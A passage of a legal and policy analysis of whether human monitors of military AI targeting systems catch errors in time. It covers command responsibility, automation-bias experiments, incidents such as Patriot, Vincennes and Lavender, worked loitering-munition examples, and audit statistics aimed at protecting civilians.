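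A commander can also face punishment for crimes that subordinates commit. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) examines the elements of command responsibility: a superior with subordinates, what the superior knew or should have known, a failure to prevent or repress the crimes, and causality. The knowledge element raises much the same question as the words "becomes apparent", which is whether a superior is responsible only for failing to act on warnings she had or also for failing to seek them out.

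The rules differ on whether commanders must seek out information about what their troops are doing. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, a superior is responsible if she knew of a breach or had information that should have enabled her to conclude that one was happening or about to happen. In 2001, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted a similar standard in its statute and declined to punish commanders merely for neglecting to acquire information. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses the words "should have known" for military commanders, which the court's judges took in a 2009 decision to require active steps to find out what their troops are doing. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined that court.

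If three platoons report that their drones have attacked people in local dress, and their commander leaves the reports unread on her desk, either standard could cover her, because she has the information. If she never set up a way to report such incidents, prosecutors have a better argument under the court's standard than under the Protocol's. A commander who builds no system-level monitoring may therefore be safer under the Protocol than one who builds it and ignores the results.

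Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, maintain that command responsibility persists however autonomous a system is. The commander's duties do persist, but a criminal conviction on that basis also requires a crime by a subordinate. A drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to identify a person under the commander who did. Yang points out that war crimes generally require intent or a closely related state of mind, which may be hard to prove when software chose the target. An operator who watches children board a bus and lets the strike continue could meet that requirement, but one who trusted a wrong label probably could not.

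Laura Dickinson, an American legal scholar whom Jensen cites, argues that administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms may suit autonomous weapons better than criminal trials, partly because they don't always require proof of intent. An army can relieve a commander who didn't read the incident reports, and ground the drones immediately, without first proving that she intended anyone to die.

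## Whether human monitors catch errors in time

A duty to monitor an attack protects civilians only if the monitor notices a problem in time to act. Researchers have studied for decades how well people supervise automated aircraft and power stations, but few of their experiments have used soldiers or targeting tasks, and armies publish only part of their own experience with human supervision.

### How people miss errors

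Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves an attack on a tractor because the software has labelled it a military truck. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an operator lets a drone fly on towards a civilian bus because no alert has appeared on her screen. People who approve targets mainly risk errors of commission, while people who monitor attacks that go ahead by default mainly risk errors of omission.

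Attention also fades when nothing happens. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes naval operators who search sonar images of the seabed for threats and may find none in a whole set. The paper cites earlier research which found that people tend to give up too soon when they search for rare objects. Someone who supervises a reliable weapon has the same difficulty, because the weapon rarely makes errors.

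A more accurate system can therefore get less careful supervision. Suppose a target-recognition system is wrong about one target in ten and its users catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so two wrong targets get through in every 100 proposals. Engineers then reduce the error rate to one in 50, but the users relax and catch only 30 per cent of the mistakes, so 1.4 in 100 get through. Civilians are still safer, but by much less than the fivefold improvement the engineers measured.

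Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, because people stop responding to them. A large volume of information can have a similar effect. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones while flying her own aircraft. If the software quickly gives her a list of targets, she may overlook a civilian aircraft that it has wrongly tagged as a threat.

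People can't see some errors however hard they look. If a screen draws the same red box around a vehicle whether the software's confidence is very high or barely better than a guess, the analyst can't tell which proposals need a second look. Human Rights Watch says that such a person is in effect applying the law to a representation of the situation that she cannot test. Trabucco, in Just Security, cites several of these problems as reasons not to rely on operators alone.

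### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

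In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. But changing an answer could correct a mistake or introduce one, so these figures measure how persuasive the advice was, not how many errors people caught.

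In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested people's trust in a robot during a simulated drone mission. In each trial, participants saw eight images of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

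In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, which had 423 participants, they reversed their answer in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes.

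The participants deferred a lot to random advice, but they had no way to check it. The symbol had disappeared, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Those in the second experiment also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Changing their minds in that position wasn't obviously foolish. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model real targeting procedures, but their task partly resembles the work of an analyst who sees a proposed target without the evidence behind it.

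People also follow wrong advice when they could easily check it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. In the third experiment, an AI gave some participants wrong advice on certain samples. Participants working without AI misclassified 4 per cent of those samples. Participants who received the wrong advice misclassified 35 per cent, or 32 per cent if the researchers had first warned them about AI errors.

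These participants had nothing to lose by being careless, and the patients were imaginary. But professionals doing familiar work also made more errors when the suggestions they were given were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

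Experience helped a good deal, but the best readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Because the AI in the study erred so often, the results may exaggerate how many patients a real product would harm. They may also understate how much each wrong suggestion would sway readers, who have less reason to doubt a product that is almost always right.

### Cadets and tired sailors

The most relevant recent experiment is somewhat encouraging for armies. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong on the easier images, where participants could check its advice against visible features, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent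 of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the other group. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and practice scores.

Some cadets had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the advice, so the rate among those who started out right must be higher. It would be about 11 per cent if the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their answers during practice.

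Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that may not fully capture the difference between people who understood the task and people who were mostly guessing.

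The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of distrust because it seems to include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change her answer. The cadet figure comes from 516 trials, which is close to the number of easy trials in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

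Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested (8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it would be if the tests were a good guide to performance on the task. In the harvest case such trust would be dangerous, because a brigade that knew the program had passed extensive tests would be less likely to question it over farmland, where those tests meant little. An army that counts testing and supervision as separate safeguards should allow for the possibility that testing weakens supervision.

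Smith and colleagues studied fatigue in 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions. In three of the sessions, software highlighted possible targets, but it sometimes missed real ones or highlighted harmless objects. The highlighting didn't improve detection while participants were alert. Their detection held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they grew more confident in their false alarms. Nobody searched without the software while tired, so the study can't show whether the highlighting protected their performance from fatigue.

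For a supervisor, misplaced confidence may matter as much as missed targets. An operator who is unsure can ask for a second opinion or hold fire, but she probably won't do either if she feels certain about a false alarm at four in the morning.

In a field study of military cadets, *Robots in the moral loop*, none of those with a robot adviser reported following its ethical advice blindly, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. This is some evidence that cadets don't regard machines as moral authorities. The study provides little information about whether they would spot a wrong label, and their reports may be mistaken, because people who follow a machine may sincerely believe they reached the conclusion themselves.

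None of these experiments tested people on stopping an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission. The evidence is therefore better for people who approve targets than for people who monitor attacks, even though most of the legal argument about supervision during use concerns monitoring.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

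During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures. The systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe failed, an automated decision aid made an error, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

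Calling these deaths examples of automation bias, as people often do, may put too much blame on the crews. An operator who accepts a machine's output because her unit taught her to is following a procedure. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that senior officers are responsible if official procedures for decision-support systems require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Making the operators more sceptical would not be enough, because their unit would still expect them to follow the automated settings.

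People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's output when it is right. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Wrongly doubting the software can kill civilians as well as let lawful targets escape, so supervisors need to know both when the machine is likely to be right and when it is likely to be wrong.

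### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said in interviews published by +972 Magazine in April 2024 that soldiers spent about 20 seconds validating a target. Lavender, an AI system, reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he used the 20 seconds mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement The Guardian published that month. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports were probably wrong to suggest that people had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

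Both explanations could be partly true. Commanders might have accepted a low level of confidence, and some officers might have checked the results for only 20 seconds. The written rule might have required an independent examination that busy units didn't carry out. Without records of individual targets, outsiders can't establish how common the quick checks were. If they happened as described, though, automation bias hardly explains them, because confirming that a person is male can't show whether he is a fighter, however carefully someone does it.

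### The air campaign against Iran

Shoker and Dorsey report that the US government credited AI-enabled systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 campaign against Iran. They also report that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day.

The gap between the two figures doesn't mean that people rejected two-thirds of the proposals. Some proposals may have been duplicates, some may have been waiting for aircraft or munitions, and the system may have produced 1,000 a day only at its peak. It is also unclear from the figures how many of the 13,000 targets came from AI.

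Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm, counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the campaign, according to Shoker and Dorsey. Human Rights Watch notes that some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties. The death toll alone can't support that claim, since civilians also die in attacks planned without AI. No published investigation appears to have established what checks staff made before any particular strike.

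Checking 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each would have taken 5.6 person-hours, so one person could have done it in a working day. At 30 minutes each, it would have taken 500 person-hours, or about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. The table also gives figures for the average number of targets struck, in case staff checked only the proposed targets that commanders intended to attack.

| Time spent on each target | 1,000 proposals a day | 342 struck targets a day |
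|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours; 1 person | 1.9 hours; 1 person |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours; 11 people | 29 hours; 4 people |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours; 63 people | 171 hours; 22 people |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours; 250 people | 684 hours; 86 people |

Sixty-three analysts is a small number for a large air campaign. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, US units using Maven with 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If those 20 people each spent an eight-hour shift only checking proposals, and had 1,000 to check between them, they would have less than ten minutes per proposal. Sixty-three analysts would have about half an hour per proposal, and their team would still be about 3 per cent of the size of the Iraq war cell's support staff.

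The calculation assumes that the targets arrive evenly through the day and that enough trained analysts exist. More importantly, it accounts for the analysts' time but not for the information they need. An analyst who spends half an hour rereading the software's summary may learn nothing new. She needs another source, such as recent video or a report from someone who has seen the building, and such sources may be scarcer than analysts.

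Watching the attacks themselves would create the same difficulty. Observing each of the 342 targets for the last 20 minutes before impact would take 114 person-hours a day, or 15 people. But it would also require 342 periods of camera coverage, often several at once and in places where the enemy might shoot down the aircraft carrying the camera.

The Pentagon has meanwhile cut some of the staff who might provide information about civilians. Shoker and Dorsey cite the department's own report that its civilian-protection centre shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Even 40 people could not have checked every target, but the cut makes it harder to blame the shortage of civilian expertise on the pressure of events in Iran.

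### Looking for errors that people caught

Published examples of people stopping an AI-proposed strike in time are hard to find, but such interventions may not be rare. Journalists and investigators can visit a house that an army has bombed, but they seldom learn about a house that an analyst removed from a target list. The best evidence would be records of rejected proposals, including the reasons for each rejection and later checks on whether it was right. Armies could publish totals from these records without identifying the targets.

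Some evidence suggests that changes in working methods improve error detection. In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants followed wrong advice less often when told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time than when told that it was right 80 per cent of the time. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide for themselves before seeing it.

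However, Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. The West Point cadets decided first too, but seldom deferred on the easier images. One plausible reason is that the cadets could still compare the aircraft with a guide after hearing the advice, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. Making an independent decision first may do little good if the person has no evidence to support it.

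### What poor monitoring is an argument for

These experiments don't by themselves show that tests can replace oversight after launch, because a supervisor's failure to notice an error doesn't make the tests any better. Anyone arguing that oversight can end at launch would also have to show either that tests and limits set in advance already deal with the errors supervisors miss, or that supervisors do more harm than good.

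The first of these is plausible for the attack on the empty island. Little is likely to change there in twenty minutes, and the commander has good information when she launches the drone. It is much less plausible for a bus that soldiers may leave at any moment, since no test of the drone can establish who is on board. It also fails if the problem is how people use a system. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have satisfied a legal review, and that the problem was the volume and speed of the targeting they made possible.

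The experiments do not establish that supervisors do more harm than good, because most compare people who have AI advice with people who don't. To decide whether to remove a supervisor, an army needs to compare the AI working alone with the AI under supervision. Even people who were badly biased by the AI's advice caught many of its errors. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the AI alone would have been wrong every time, but the least experienced radiologists got a fifth of them right and the most experienced almost half. Vicente and Matute's participants got about two-thirds right despite the wrong advice.

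To calculate the net benefit, the army would also have to count the cases where people overrule a correct output, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The result could be positive or negative for a particular system. The testing tool that the Defense Innovation Unit was looking for in March 2026 would make this comparison directly.

Someone who concludes instead that armies should improve monitoring must assume that the causes of failure can be changed and that changing them will help enough. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether people catch errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An army can give analysts more time and better evidence for reviewing a list of buildings, and it can shorten a night shift. But it can't train an operator to assess a blurred figure, decide, and send a command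 in the last two seconds of a drone's flight, so the assumption is much more plausible for some tasks than for others.

Where human monitors can't catch errors in time, keeping one for appearance's sake can be worse than having none. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. A commander who believes that an operator will catch mistakes may send a drone into a street where she would never have sent it unsupervised.

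The case for not using a system at all requires two other premises. The first is that no workable combination of tests, limits and supervision would reduce the danger to a lawful level. The second, if the aim is to protect civilians, is that whatever the army does instead will harm fewer of them. Vicente and Matute's results illustrate how the second can be true, since their participants did the job well alone and much worse with a faulty assistant. But the alternative can also harm civilians, as when NATO pilots mistakenly bombed refugees in Kosovo without an AI system proposing the target.

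Whether the software makes civilians safer depends heavily on what the army would do without it. If the army would attack 100 carefully examined targets instead of 1,000 hastily approved ones, civilians would probably be safer without the software. If it would attack the same 1,000 with older maps and less intelligence, they might well be in greater danger. An army that defends its software by citing the second alternative should explain why it couldn't choose the first.

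## What monitoring would have to include to satisfy distinction

An army that keeps using its targeting software has to decide what its monitors will look at and what they can stop. Few of these arrangements are named in treaties. Most follow from the general duties to verify targets, take constant care and call off an attack that proves unlawful, and some are sensible but not legally required.

In the tables below, "required" means the measure is an obligation under a treaty or customary rule, usually as far as feasible. "Arguable" means lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the measure follows from such a rule. "Good practice" means the measure would help but no general rule requires it.

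### Each attack

| For each attack | Required | Arguable | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current view of the target area | Up-to-date information before launch | Continued observation until impact | A maximum age for the information |
| The basis for the identification | Evidence that the target is a military objective now | Knowing what else could trigger a strike | A written record of the evidence |
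| Signs of civilians or surrender | Acting on signs that make the attack unlawful | Looking for them throughout the attack | A list of likely signs for that place |
| A trained person with authority to stop | Teaching the law to those who carry out attacks | Assigning someone to watch each attack | Rehearsals with hidden faults |
| A working means of stopping | Choosing a weapon that has one, if this is feasible and would reduce harm | Building one into every autonomous weapon | Measuring how long it takes |
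| A safe default if the link fails | Nothing general; specific rules for some mines | Breaking off, or a time limit | Trials under jamming |

According to the ICRC, commanders must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. How recent the information must be depends on the target. An hour-old photograph may be recent enough for a radar on a hilltop, but not for a bus.

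To judge an identification, an operator needs to know what the software matched, such as a shape or a heat signature, and what else in the area would match. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing this is making an indiscriminate attack. That conclusion seems right, because she can't have verified the targets if she doesn't know what the weapon might strike. Under Additional Protocol I, if doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, she must presume that it is civilian.

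A rule separate from distinction in the strict sense forbids attacks on fighters who have surrendered or who are defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. A monitor trained to look only for civilians could therefore watch an unlawful attack without recognising it. The ICRC adds that deploying swarms of weapons that can't recognise surrender might amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law also prohibits. Civilians near a lawful target raise the separate question of proportionality, but the same monitor can look for them.

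The person watching also needs the authority to act. If a lieutenant must phone a colonel before she can stop a drone, the call takes up some of the time she has to act. Organisations also have to assign people to oversight and train them, as Gaube and colleagues stress.

A timer or self-destruct mechanism helps when the link fails, but the ICRC says such a feature does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The safety of a weapon's default response to a lost link also depends on where the weapon is. A drone that drops when it loses contact may be harmless over the sea but dangerous over a village.

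### A lorry at minute 25

Even when an attack has everything in the table's first column, the monitor may still be unable to help. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The munition has 40 minutes to find an enemy army lorry in a square four kilometres wide. Reconnaissance shows no civilian traffic at launch, but at minute 25 a civilian lorry drives into the square, and the munition later selects it as a target. The software alerts the operator 12 seconds before impact. She needs 15 seconds to study the picture, recognise the lorry as civilian and send an abort command, which takes another 2 seconds to reach the munition. The command would arrive 17 seconds after the alert, 5 seconds after impact.

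To save the driver, she would have to decide within 10 seconds. If half her decisions take longer than 15 seconds, she would still be too late half the time even if the alert came 17 seconds before impact. A commander who knows these timings should plan the attack as if nobody were supervising it.

The operator might have had several minutes if someone had seen the lorry enter the square. Seeing it would take a second camera, since the munition's own camera covers only the area it is searching. Without one, the commander has to change the attack itself.

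Suppose civilian lorries enter the square at random, on average once every 100 minutes, and the munition would attack 30 per cent of them. The expected number of such attacks over a full 40-minute search is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. The table shows how four remedies change this figure, assuming that the munition doesn't find an enemy lorry first.

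| Remedy | What happens to the lorry at minute 25 | Chance of hitting a civilian lorry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The munition hits it | 11% | – |
| The operator must confirm before the dive | The munition circles until she decides | 2%, if she wrongly approves one in five | No attack without a link |
| A 20-minute search | It arrives after the search has ended | 6% | Less time to find the enemy |
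| A square half as wide | It may never enter the square | 6% | Less ground covered |
| Tanks only, with 1% of civilian lorries mistaken for tanks | The munition probably ignores it | 0.4% | Army lorries escape |

Requiring the operator to confirm the target before the dive works because the 17 seconds she needs then delay the strike rather than an order to abort it. If she does nothing, the munition does not strike. In that mode, the munition is also no longer an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each target. But she still has to tell a civilian lorry from an army one, and an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link.

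A shorter search would have saved this driver only because he arrived at minute 25. The commander couldn't have known when he would arrive, so the 6 per cent is a better guide to what the limit achieves. If lorries come from all directions, halving the width of the square only halves the number that cross it, although it cuts the area by three-quarters. The commander would do better to move the square so that no road runs through it.

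The narrower class of target makes the largest difference in this example. The exact figure depends on invented error rates, but the reasoning is sound because civilians drive lorries and don't drive tanks. The ICRC similarly says that a weapon that looks for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians, whereas one that looks for a type of military submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship.

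The law sets no threshold for how low these percentages must be. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, but gives no figure for "reasonably expect". A commander could argue that an 11 per cent risk is too low to count as a reasonable expectation. That argument would be harder to make if she launched ten such munitions, because the chance of at least one hitting a civilian lorry would be about 70 per cent.

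### When limits set in advance are enough

Live observation matters less where nothing relevant can change between launch and impact. Suppose a navy sends a weapon to search a patch of open sea for enemy warships for 30 minutes. A fast ferry travelling at 40 knots covers 20 nautical miles in that time. If the navy's radar picture is current and shows no civilian vessel in the patch or within 20 nautical miles of it, none can arrive before the search ends. If the picture is 15 minutes old at launch, it has to show no civilian vessel within 30 nautical miles.

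The same calculation shows why the method seldom works on land. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres during the loitering munition's 40-minute search. The commander would need a belt that wide with no civilian vehicles in it, or a physical barrier. The ICRC reports that armies mostly use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or where measures such as barriers keep them out.

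Limits set in advance can reasonably stand in for live observation if all of these conditions hold:

- Every object that could trigger a strike is a military objective by nature, such as a warship or a military radar.
- Recent evidence shows that no civilians are in the area, and none can reach it before the weapon stops.
- The weapon can't leave the area or exceed its time limit, even if the enemy interferes with it, and it ends up harmless.
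- The commander has capped the number of strikes and judged the harm that each could do.
- Watching would add no information that could change the decision, or isn't feasible.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals might lead a weapon into a shipping lane while its computer still places it inside the permitted area. The weapon would need to check its position independently of those signals, or stop if it couldn't.

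Each condition also applies to the whole group of weapons a commander launches. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways nobody programmed, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. If so, tests of a single drone would give the commander little reason to trust limits that depend on how fifty drones behave together.

Even when the sea around a warship seems empty, there are reasons to monitor an attack. A small wooden fishing boat may not show up on radar, and the warship's crew may surrender or take to life rafts. Limiting the attack to one strike per ship would reduce the danger to survivors, but it wouldn't protect a crew that surrendered before the first strike.

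The ICRC would still want a person to supervise the weapon wherever feasible. Under the existing duty to take feasible precautions, the argument for supervision weakens as the conditions above become more certain to hold, because it is hard to call a precaution obligatory if it could protect almost no one. Those conditions will almost never hold for an attack on an inhabited area.

### Each fielded system

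| For each fielded system | Required | Arguable | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error records | Nothing general | Collecting reports so that commanders learn of known faults | Logging every input and output |
| Audits of strikes | Nothing general | Looking for faults that nobody has reported | Random samples, checked against independent evidence |
| Civilian-harm reports from outside the force | Considering relevant reports that reach a commander | Seeking them out | A public way to submit them |
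| Triggers for suspension | Taking a known fault into account in the next attack | Suspending use throughout the force | Error limits set before fielding |
| A route back to testers and reviewers | For parties to the Protocol, reviewing a weapon whose function has changed | Reviewing an unchanged weapon after new evidence | A deadline for an answer |

The first column has little in it because the law mostly covers attacks rather than fleets. Kwik also concedes that tracking civilian harm after every strike could divert surveillance aircraft from other tasks. Developers can reduce this burden by building recorders into the software, much as aircraft makers fit flight recorders.

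Many armed forces already assess their strikes, and assessment is the last of the six phases in NATO's targeting cycle. But Kwik says most assessments focus on whether the strike achieved its purpose and whether to attack again. An assessor who sees a burning vehicle may record a success without finding out who was inside. To measure errors of distinction, auditors need independent evidence of what the target was.

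Some of that evidence can come only from people on the ground. Relatives, hospitals, journalists and aid organisations may know who died in a house that the army saw only from above. Their reports can be mistaken, and a party to the war may try to manipulate them, so staff have to assess each source. Under US guidance described in the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), staff should detect harm proactively and decide whether it is "more likely than not" that it occurred. The centre also advised the command running the 2025 air campaign in Yemen on how far it could rely on reports from local organisations.

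That standard suits monitoring because an army that acted only on proof beyond reasonable doubt would keep using a faulty system while it investigated. Suspending a sound system by mistake might mean only a few days without one type of drone.

Suspension can be narrower than grounding every unit. In Kwik's example of drones that misread local clothing, he would accept a platoon commander who has seen the other platoons' reports and stops using the drone, uses it only after extra surveillance has found no local civilians, or keeps it for defence in places where there are none. He would not accept a commander who merely checks that nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothes, because at that point the reports show only that the drones misidentify local people. Clothing is a guess at the cause, and if the guess is wrong, the check will not protect them.

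The reports must also reach the people who tested and approved the system. Kwik points out that most rules on repeating a review wouldn't trigger a new one here, because the army had learned more about the drones but the drones themselves hadn't changed. A reviewer who received the reports could bar the drones from regions where people dress that way, a restriction that no single platoon commander could impose on the others.

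### An audit of 200 identifications

An army that sets a trigger for suspension has to choose a number. Suppose auditors check 200 of a system's identifications and raise an alarm if they find six or more errors. If the system gets each identification wrong independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm is

1 − Σ C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), summed over k from 0 to 5.

The table gives the result for several error rates, and for a stricter rule that raises the alarm at four errors.

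| True error rate | Expected errors in 200 | Chance of an alarm at six errors | Chance of an alarm at four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 2% | 4 | 21% | 57% |
| 3% | 6 | 56% | 85% |
| 5% | 10 | 94% | 99% |

If testers found an error rate of 1 per cent and that rate has not changed, the six-error rule gives a false alarm less than 2 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, the rule detects the rise about 94 per cent of the time. It is much worse at detecting smaller rises. If the rate has risen to 3 per cent, the system still passes the audit nearly half the time.

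The stricter rule catches more of these cases but gives a false alarm in about one audit in seven. Even under the six-error rule, an army that audits weekly will more likely than not have at least one false alarm a year, so it should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Requiring an operator to confirm every target while engineers investigate might be tolerable if the alarm is false, but grounding the fleet each time might tempt commanders to ignore the audits.

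An overall error rate can also hide a local fault. Suppose the rate jumps from 1 to 10 per cent in one province that supplies a tenth of the identifications. The overall rate rises only to 1.9 per cent, and the alarm sounds less than one time in five. To find a fault like the clothing one, auditors would have to count errors separately for each region, which means checking more identifications.

The auditors may miss errors too. If they recognise only half of the misidentifications, they will measure a true rate of 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent, and the chance of an alarm will fall from 94 to about 38 per cent. This makes reports from outside the force important, because an audit that relies on the drone's own video may repeat the drone's mistake.

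If the system errs at the 5 per cent rate, auditors who check all 200 identifications can expect to find about ten errors. If they stop at the sixth error, they will on average have checked 120 identifications. If the 200 are a sample drawn from 2,000, the fleet has probably made about 100 errors, and where identifications lead to attacks, some of these errors will have killed people.

System-level monitoring can't replace a check on each attack, because an audit of whether a system identifies targets correctly can miss a change in a target's status. A system could identify 200 buses correctly and pass the audit without an error, even if soldiers had left half of them before the strikes. Only someone with current information about a particular bus can prevent a strike on it after the soldiers have left.

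### Decision-support systems

Software that proposes targets needs most of the same measures, but at different times. The default is safe because nothing happens until a person approves. The danger is that people come to approve targets automatically, or that an approval stays in force after the facts behind it have changed.

Before she decides, the analyst needs to see the date of each piece of evidence, so she can tell whether it is current. She also needs to see the video or intercept behind the identification, and at least one source that the software didn't use. She needs the authority to reject a proposal and enough time to examine it, and she must not be subject to a quota that penalises her for rejecting too many.

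Somebody must also be able to withdraw a target between approval and strike. The simplest safeguard is to give each approval an expiry time. A commander might let approval of a barracks stand for several days but make approval of a hotel where troops are staying lapse after an hour, so that someone has to check the hotel again. A study group of the International Law Association, which the ICRC quotes, rejected sweeping or anticipatory classification of targets because it would negate the duty to "continually validate the nature of a proposed target". A list of 1,000 targets with no expiry times comes close to such classification.

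Records for these systems have to include what people did as well as what the software produced. In Kwik's chat-program case, the fault appeared only when officers phrased their questions urgently, so nobody could have found it from a log of the answers alone. Kwik would first suspend the program. Even if engineers then found the cause, he would prefer to retire the program and test it further, because a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation. Telling officers to avoid certain words would address only the reaction already found.

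If analysts reject 2 per cent of proposals, the software may be excellent or the analysts may be barely checking its output. Auditors could help to tell which by checking 200 approvals and 200 rejections. Shoker and Dorsey want independent overseers to audit both the technology and the way people work with it, and would require states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. No treaty clearly imposes that burden of proof, but a state that kept these records could partly meet it.

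### Who would do the work

Handling audits and outside reports takes staff, and the United States has recently cut those best placed to do it. During 2025 the Department of War cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from about 40 to nine. The office trained staff, advised commands and developed methods for assessing civilian harm, and it continued some of this work during the cuts. Auditing AI was not its job, but in June 2025 it ran a week-long course for people who assess harm, which covered how to recognise misidentified targets. An army that wanted to know how often its software misidentifies civilians as fighters would need people with that training.

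Monitoring would also need somewhere to keep its results. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. In the Department of War's slightly different account, it stopped developing a data platform, which stalled work on a central repository. In either case, analysts lost a tool they could have used to find out whether incidents in different commands had a common cause.

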